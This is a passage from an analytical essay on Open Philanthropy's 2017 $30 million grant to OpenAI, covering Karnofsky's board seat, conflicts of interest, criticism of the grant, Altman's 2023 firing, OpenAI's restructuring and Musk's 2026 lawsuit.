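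Karnofsky added that the foundation had talked extensively with the Future of Humanity Institute and MIRI about the pros and cons. He did not say whether they had approved of the grant. Two weeks earlier in New York, he was asked more broadly about bets that could make things worse. He said that a funder that rejects every project with a risk of harm will lose many of its best opportunities. He promised to do the homework and act honourably, but doing so would not settle whether *M* is positive.

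### How large was $30 million?

The foundation expected the size of the grant to surprise readers, and wrote that explaining its full thinking would be "prohibitively difficult". Its only previous general support grant to MIRI, made in 2016, was $500,000, a sixtieth of the OpenAI grant. In October 2017 it gave MIRI another $3.75 million over three years (Open Philanthropy, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*, 2017), an eighth of what OpenAI got over the same length of time.

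Part of the gap reflects how much money each organisation could use. The second MIRI grant was meant to cover about half of MIRI's annual budget, which implies a budget of around $2.5 million. Ten million dollars a year would have been four times that budget, and the foundation was often reluctant to provide too large a share of any group's funding. OpenAI had other large donors, so the foundation was comfortable with its share.

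The $30 million grant was 3% of the $1 billion that OpenAI's backers had pledged, but pledges may not be paid in full. Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, donated $38 million in its early years, according to *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (Ruwitch, 2026), a report on Musk's lawsuit against the company. The foundation had promised nearly four-fifths as much, which makes it harder to dismiss the grant as too small to affect what OpenAI could do.

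### The ties between the two organisations

The foundation disclosed at the bottom of the grant page that the OpenAI researchers Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano were also its technical advisers. Both lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

These ties affected the evidence for the grant as well as the decision to make it. The foundation had judged OpenAI and DeepMind to be the leading candidates "based in large part" on the views of its technical advisers, two of whom worked at OpenAI. Karnofsky was normally one of the two people who approved the foundation's grants, and this grant put him on OpenAI's board.

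In his essay on hits-based giving, Karnofsky had already defended taking such risks so as not to miss friends' best ideas. He acknowledged that close relationships bring a "greatly elevated risk" that Open Philanthropy's staff are not being objective. He said this would be a major problem if the aim were to find the grants with the strongest evidence, but that the drawbacks were less clear for a funder looking for hits.

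That defence only partly fits this grant. It makes most sense for an obscure idea that the funder would hear about only through friends. OpenAI was already famous and had wealthy backers, so the foundation would have known about it even if Amodei and Christiano had been kept out of the assessment. The foundation would have lost their knowledge of the field, a real but smaller loss. It followed two of the essay's safeguards by disclosing the ties and seeking outside views, but it did not report on the grant page whether staff without such ties had examined the case.

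Readers could at least weigh the relationships for themselves, which would have been harder five months later. Open Philanthropy stated in a footnote to the essay that, as of August 2017, it no longer wrote publicly about personal relationships with partner organisations.

### Hoffman's objection

Some people thought that a board seat for 3% of OpenAI's eventual endowment was a bargain, but the blogger Benjamin Ross Hoffman (2017) argued in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* that the low price was a warning sign. He reasoned that if the money meant little to OpenAI, it must have been getting something else, probably the foundation's public support. He called this "mutual validation". By his count, the grant was larger than all the foundation's other AI safety grants combined.

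Hoffman was less worried about people who already followed AI safety than about newcomers a year later, who would see OpenAI on the foundation's list of safety grants and take that as an endorsement. If MIRI and the other groups the foundation funded had not spoken out about OpenAI's problems, newcomers might even see a consensus.

A commenter writing as Aceso Under Glass, who disclosed a friendship with "the strongest link" between the two organisations, replied that Hoffman had no evidence for treating the deal as pure social manoeuvring. The commenter doubted that OpenAI needed the foundation's approval, since it already had money, famous founders and all the recruits it wanted. The commenter suggested that OpenAI perhaps valued the foundation's advice and would have given the seat away, but charged for it so that it could more easily refuse other organisations. Another commenter pointed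 out that the $1 billion was only pledged, and that $30 million might be a much larger share of the money OpenAI could use.

Hoffman replied that if the money mattered to OpenAI, the foundation was substantially scaling up an organisation that he believed would increase AI risk. If the money did not matter, he argued, OpenAI was getting the foundation's endorsement in return.

The commenters were more convincing about motives. OpenAI had come to the foundation for money, and the foundation had proposed the deal, which is not what one would expect if an organisation were seeking approval. Musk's $38 million also suggests that the grant was a meaningful sum. But that leaves the other half of Hoffman's dilemma, which is whether the money did harm. Hoffman was also right that a grant sends a signal, whatever its motive. The foundation had kept its 2016 grant to MIRI small partly because a large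 one might have suggested a stronger endorsement than it intended. By the same reasoning, $30 million was a very strong endorsement of OpenAI.

### What Karnofsky told Wiblin

A week before the interview came out, OpenAI (2018) announced that Musk was leaving its board, which would avoid a future conflict of interest as his car company, Tesla, did more work on AI. The remaining directors were Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and Karnofsky, the only one who had not helped found OpenAI. OpenAI planned to add another director soon.

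Wiblin asked Karnofsky whether he had made a useful contribution on OpenAI's board. Karnofsky said that the seat belonged to Open Philanthropy and that he was filling it for the time being. He declined to separate what he had done from what OpenAI had done, saying that as a board member he was part of the organisation and that it would not be appropriate to go through its internal conversations. Directors commonly keep such conversations confidential, but Karnofsky's influence on OpenAI was supposed to justify the grant, and his silence left outsiders unable to tell what OpenAI would have done without him.

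Karnofsky said the test at renewal would be whether OpenAI was on track to become an organisation that was really focused on safety and did everything it could to improve it. Open Philanthropy would be happy to continue the relationship if so, regardless of who deserved the credit, and would stop if not.

Karnofsky believed that OpenAI's leaders were "genuinely and thoroughly, passionately committed to safety", although they had had "plenty of disagreements" with the foundation about what that meant. Less than a year earlier, the foundation had known of no clear disagreements. He called the conversations with OpenAI fruitful and expected them to end well.

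The threat to stop funding was also likely to weaken as OpenAI raised more money elsewhere, because losing the foundation's support would then matter less. OpenAI announced new donors along with Musk's departure, and said it was broadening its base of funders to pay for more staff and computing power.

### The questions the foundation set itself

The foundation planned an informal review every year and a more thorough one at the end of the three-year term. Open Philanthropy listed three main questions for following up on the grant:

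- Has the partnership led to concrete differences in what OpenAI does, to changes in the foundation's own thinking, or to both?
- Does OpenAI still seem to be one of the few leading AI research groups, judging by its talent and its likelihood of making progress toward transformative AI?
- How closely do the foundation and OpenAI's leaders agree on the key issues about the risks of advanced AI?

Renewal would depend on two further questions, joined by "and/or":

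- Does OpenAI appear to be a significant positive force for reducing the risks of advanced AI?
- Is the foundation's involvement tangibly helping OpenAI to become a positive force for AI safety?

Because of the "or", OpenAI could qualify for renewal even if Karnofsky had made no difference there, which matches what he told Wiblin about credit. The original case for the grant was stricter because it depended on the partnership, so it holds only if the foundation's involvement changed what OpenAI did.

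## What became of the board seat, and the dispute over the grant

Karnofsky was one of four directors of OpenAI when his interview with Wiblin came out in February 2018. A year later the board had eight directors, according to Loeber's *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, which reconstructs its membership from archived web pages and tax filings. This halved the foundation's share of the votes. The new directors included Reid Hoffman, the founder of LinkedIn, Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora, and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur.

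In March 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary, controlled by the nonprofit's board, that could take money from investors. This was the biggest change to OpenAI's governance during Karnofsky's time as a director, and the foundation had wanted a say in governance. Neither his position nor his vote appears to be public.

The three-year grant ran out in 2020. Open Philanthropy does not appear to have published the in-depth review it had planned for then or announced a renewal. Karnofsky stayed on the board for about another year and a half.

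### From Karnofsky to Toner

In 2021 a group of former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, a rival laboratory. They included Dario Amodei, one of the technical advisers whose views had shaped the 2017 grant, and his sister Daniela, by then Karnofsky's wife. Karnofsky left OpenAI's board that autumn, citing a potential conflict of interest. Loeber found no announcement of the departure, but did find that OpenAI removed Karnofsky's name from its website between October and November.

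Helen Toner joined the board on 8 September. She succeeded Karnofsky, according to Kanebridge News' *The OpenAI Board Member Who Clashed With Sam Altman Shares Her Side*. She had worked under him at Open Philanthropy and was now director of strategy at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, whose launch the foundation had funded.

It is unclear who chose Toner for the board. OpenAI (2021) praised her knowledge of AI policy when it announced her appointment, but did not say who had proposed her. Loeber thought Karnofsky had probably picked her, because Karnofsky and Toner had a shared past and because Loeber was under the impression that the foundation's seat was permanent. A reader objected that the deal had covered only three years, so Karnofsky might have nominated Toner but could not have forced OpenAI to accept her. Karnofsky later spoke of a seat "for a few years". It is therefore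 doubtful that the foundation still had a seat to pass on, so it is hard to credit or blame the grant for what Toner did on the board.

### The firing of Sam Altman

Hoffman and two other directors left in the first seven months of 2023, and the board did not replace them. The six remaining directors were Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, who worked at OpenAI, and D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner, who did not.

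On 17 November 2023 the three outside directors and Sutskever dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed Brockman from the board. Sutskever had earlier written a memo for the outside directors. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he recalls that one or all of them had asked him for screenshots to support what he had told them.

Most of OpenAI's employees then threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and within a week the directors agreed to his return. Fortune (2023) reported that Bret Taylor, a former chair of Twitter, would lead a new board that included Larry Summers, a former US Treasury Secretary. D'Angelo stayed on the board, while Toner and McCauley resigned.

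As she left the board, Toner (2023) wrote that the decision had been about the board's ability to supervise the company, and that the directors had not wanted to slow OpenAI down. In a May 2024 interview, she accused Altman of repeated dishonesty (Hetzner, 2024). The new board rejected her account. It had hired the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people, reviewed more than 30,000 documents and found that no safety concern had required replacing Altman. This finding contradicts Toner less directly than it seems to, because a board can stop trusting its chief executive without having found a product unsafe.

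### The restructuring and Musk's lawsuit

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn the nonprofit into a minority shareholder with no control over the business. The attorneys general of California and Delaware blocked that plan, and OpenAI adopted a different one in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake of 26%, then worth about $130 billion, and can appoint and dismiss the company's directors. In decisions about safety and security, OpenAI's mission legally takes precedence over profit. A committee of the nonprofit's board can stop the company from releasing a model.

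The nonprofit also lost a limit on Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology. Those rights would have ended once OpenAI built artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of the work people do. They now last until 2032 whether or not it does. The safety committee has great formal power, but it began with four part-time members and no permanent staff. The directors in 2023 also had the power to dismiss Altman, but they could not make his dismissal last.

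Musk's case against OpenAI came to trial in spring 2026. He accused Altman and Brockman of abandoning a charity's mission in order to enrich insiders, and several former directors testified about how the board had worked. McCauley had joined in November 2018, so she served alongside Karnofsky for almost three years. She testified that OpenAI's structure had made her "cautiously optimistic", but that the structure depended on the leadership keeping the board informed. The Mendocino Voice (2026) quoted her as saying, "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us." Toner testified that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, the Daily Journal reported. Altman replied "I believe so" when Musk's lawyer asked him whether he was completely trustworthy, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

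David Schizer, a governance expert paid by Musk's side, told the jury that the nonprofit had given up a lot in its 2023 and 2025 deals without properly valuing what it got in return. He assumed that Musk's lawyers would prove their version of the facts. OpenAI's lawyer pointed out that the nonprofit's stake was now worth about $200 billion.

The jury sided with OpenAI, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026). The jury decided the case on the time limit for suing, so the verdict did not settle whether OpenAI had kept to its mission. The testimony still matters for the grant because the foundation had assumed that a director could influence OpenAI from the inside, and a director who learns of a major product launch from social media is poorly placed to do that. However, ChatGPT came out a year after Karnofsky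 left, and the directors may have known more while he was on the board.

### Did the money speed OpenAI up?

Some critics believe the grant did harm by bringing powerful AI closer. Moskovitz, whose fortune paid for it, reread messages from around 2016, talked to Karnofsky and concluded that it had not. He was effectively certain that OpenAI would have started without the foundation. He thought it would most likely have run short of money sooner, and so would have held its 2019 fundraising and created the for-profit earlier. Its original donors might also have given more. He remembered Altman inviting the foundation to join in, "no worries if not," rather than bargaining for money.

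OpenAI had started more than a year before the grant, so it is easy to accept that it would have existed anyway. The serious objection is that it would have had less money or worse terms. In 2017 OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing, which was a quarter of its functional expenses, so the total was about $32 million. OpenAI would have noticed the loss of the foundation's $10 million a year, which was nearly a third of that total. The full $30 million would have covered about 11 months of spending at the 2017 rate.

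One of Moskovitz's critics compared research at the frontier of AI to drawing balls from an urn. Say each draw costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing a breakthrough impressive enough to attract big investors. The grant pays for 30 draws, and what they add depends on how many OpenAI could have afforded anyway:

- With no other money, the chance of at least one breakthrough rises from zero to 26%.
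- With $100 million from elsewhere, it rises from 63% to 73%.
- With $1 billion from elsewhere, it was already above 99.99%, and the grant adds almost nothing.

OpenAI's backers had pledged $1 billion but paid in far less, so its position was closer to the middle case than to the last one. Moskovitz called the urn a bad analogy. He had been on the board of Vicarious, another AI laboratory, and had seen investors fund it because they liked its story and some smaller milestones. He argued that to survive, OpenAI needed only a model good enough to raise another $30 million at some price, not one worth $1 billion.

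That is a good reply to the claim that the grant saved OpenAI. It is weaker against the claim that the grant helped a little, because raising money early usually means giving up more for it. But if Moskovitz is right about the timing, the grant also delayed the for-profit by some months, which people who blame commercial pressure for OpenAI's later conduct should count in the grant's favour. He hoped the grant had slowed AI down overall, but the evidence doesn't show that.

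The grant may have sped up OpenAI more by encouraging people to work there than by providing money. A supporter of the grant argued in 2023 that people sympathetic to effective altruism who went to work at OpenAI had brought powerful AI forward by six months to three years, and that the cash had done very little by comparison. The foundation's endorsement may have encouraged some of them, though most would have gone anyway. If the grant accounts for 1% of that effect, it brought powerful AI forward by two to 11 days. If it accounts for 10%, it did so by 18 days to nearly four months. The supporter thought having these people at OpenAI was probably good on balance, because some worked on safety and others gained influence. Hoffman, the blogger who attacked the grant in 2017, had worried that the endorsement would encourage newcomers to work at OpenAI.

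### Did the seat buy influence?

Of those close to the grant, Moskovitz has given the most specific description of what Karnofsky did on the board. He wrote that Karnofsky was "holding space for safety and governance concerns" and encouraging the other leaders to spend time on them. He added that he was unsure what he could legally share, and that it is hard to show what any one director changed. Someone else recalled a researcher at the foundation mentioning positive changes that a confidentiality agreement kept her from describing. Outsiders cannot check this secondhand account, so it should count for very little.

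In July 2023, one defender thought the grant had already proved worthwhile, because OpenAI had just promised 20% of its computing power to alignment research over four years. Others found the promise less impressive. It covered only the computing power OpenAI had then, and the amount used to train leading models was growing about 4.2-fold a year. If OpenAI's total grew as fast, a fifth of its 2023 computing power would be less than 0.1% of its 2027 total. Karnofsky had also left the board almost two years before the promise, and OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for the work in 2024.

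The day after Altman's firing, supporters of the grant still considered the board seat a good bet, but they feared that Altman and Brockman would either start a less careful lab or return to OpenAI and push out the directors who cared most about safety. Four days later, the second outcome had largely happened.

In 2024 a critic argued more harshly that the grant had been a foreseeable mistake. Companies almost never turn down huge profits and power, the critic said, so OpenAI was always likely to put progress ahead of safety, whatever its founders promised. In the critic's view, the board's failure to remove Altman showed how little influence the foundation had gained, while the grant had made OpenAI more respectable and encouraged people to work there. The critic added that the same money could have supported an organisation the size of MIRI for about a decade. The critic wanted outsiders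 to re-examine every major decision involving those responsible for the grant, and named Karnofsky and Christiano.

An AI safety researcher replied that the foundation had made the grant for the partnership, not to make OpenAI go faster, so showing that OpenAI had turned out badly was not enough. Just after the firing, bettors had considered it plausible that Altman would stay out. If he had, the critic would hardly have called the effect on governance underwhelming. The critic found this only slightly persuasive, because the foundation knew OpenAI far better than the average bettor did.

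The reply is right that a bad result doesn't prove a bad bet, particularly for a foundation that expected most of its bets to fail. The critic's argument about profit also fits 2017 poorly, since OpenAI had no shareholders then and created its for-profit arm two years later. But there were already grounds for the general worry in 2017. Hoffman had argued that OpenAI would increase the danger from AI, and the foundation did not explain on its grant page how one director would prevail if the others disagreed.

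Others think the seat was worth having and that the mistake came later, when the foundation and its allies did not fight hard enough to keep it. At the start of 2023 about half the board seemed to care a great deal about AI safety, and a year later both Toner and McCauley had gone. This is a fair criticism of how the directors handled the firing, which took the staff and investors by surprise and came without a public explanation that could win them over. It is less fair to the foundation, which probably had no right to a seat after 2020, and even a permanent seat would not have stopped the staff from threatening to leave.

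### Karnofsky's verdict and his move to Anthropic

In January 2023, about five weeks after ChatGPT came out, Dwarkesh Patel asked Karnofsky on the Dwarkesh Podcast about grants that might do harm. Karnofsky agreed that faster AI progress leaves less time to prepare and is bad in itself, but did not accept that OpenAI was a negative force. He thought it had set some important precedents and was more concerned about the risks of AI than its likely replacement would have been. He added that the grant was a separate matter, because much of its purpose was to give Open Philanthropy a part in OpenAI's early decisions.

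The podcast's transcript garbles his overall verdict. In it, he seems to deny that the grant was among the foundation's better ones, but he then adds "not one of the worse ones", and the rest of his answer also suggests he meant to rank it among the better ones. Either way, he was defending it. He gave no example of a decision he had changed, and he was speaking ten months before the firing.

Later in 2023 Karnofsky stopped running Open Philanthropy to work directly on AI risk, and in 2025 he joined Anthropic. His wife is its president, and her brother Dario is its chief executive. He has a professional and a family interest in one of OpenAI's main competitors, which is relevant when weighing anything he now says about OpenAI.

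People disagree about whether Anthropic's founding counts for or against the grant. Those who trust the company can argue that the foundation was right to get close to these researchers, who went on to build a laboratory with a stronger commitment to safety. Others see a second company racing to build the same dangerous technology. The grant probably deserves little of the credit or blame, because Dario Amodei already worked at OpenAI and advised the foundation before the grant, and would have had the same reasons to leave without it. The clearest connection is Anthropic's effect on what the grant had achieved, since its founding led the director whom the foundation had put on OpenAI's board to leave.

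### The foundation's own questions

Open Philanthropy had planned to look first for concrete differences in what OpenAI did, or changes in its own thinking. No one involved seems to have publicly named either. Altman's firing was concrete, but it happened more than three years after the grant ended, was reversed within a week and involved a director who may or may not have held the foundation's seat.

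OpenAI is still one of the few leading AI research groups. Open Philanthropy predicted this when OpenAI was a small nonprofit, and the prediction has held up better than the rest of its 2017 case for the grant.

The foundation's agreement with OpenAI's leaders has not lasted as well. It called them "highly value-aligned" in 2017, and Karnofsky still spoke well of OpenAI in early 2023. Since then, one of his former employees has voted to dismiss OpenAI's chief executive, and Karnofsky has joined a competitor. The foundation would have trouble repeating its 2017 description today, though neither event is an official statement of its views.

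Renewal was to depend on whether OpenAI was reducing the risks of AI, or Open Philanthropy was helping it to do so. The evidence on OpenAI itself is mixed. Rosie Campbell, who worked on a team there that studied the risks of advanced AI, testified for Musk that OpenAI had become more focused on products and had told her in 2024 that it was dissolving her team. She doubted that it could achieve its mission without such work. But the nonprofit still controls the company, and in 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Christiano to its board and its safety committee. Christiano, one of the two OpenAI researchers whose ties to Karnofsky Open Philanthropy had disclosed in 2017, now helps oversee whether OpenAI may release its models.

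The foundation's formal involvement ended with the grant in 2020, or at the latest when Karnofsky left the board in 2021. Only the people who served on the board with him know whether that involvement provided tangible help before then.
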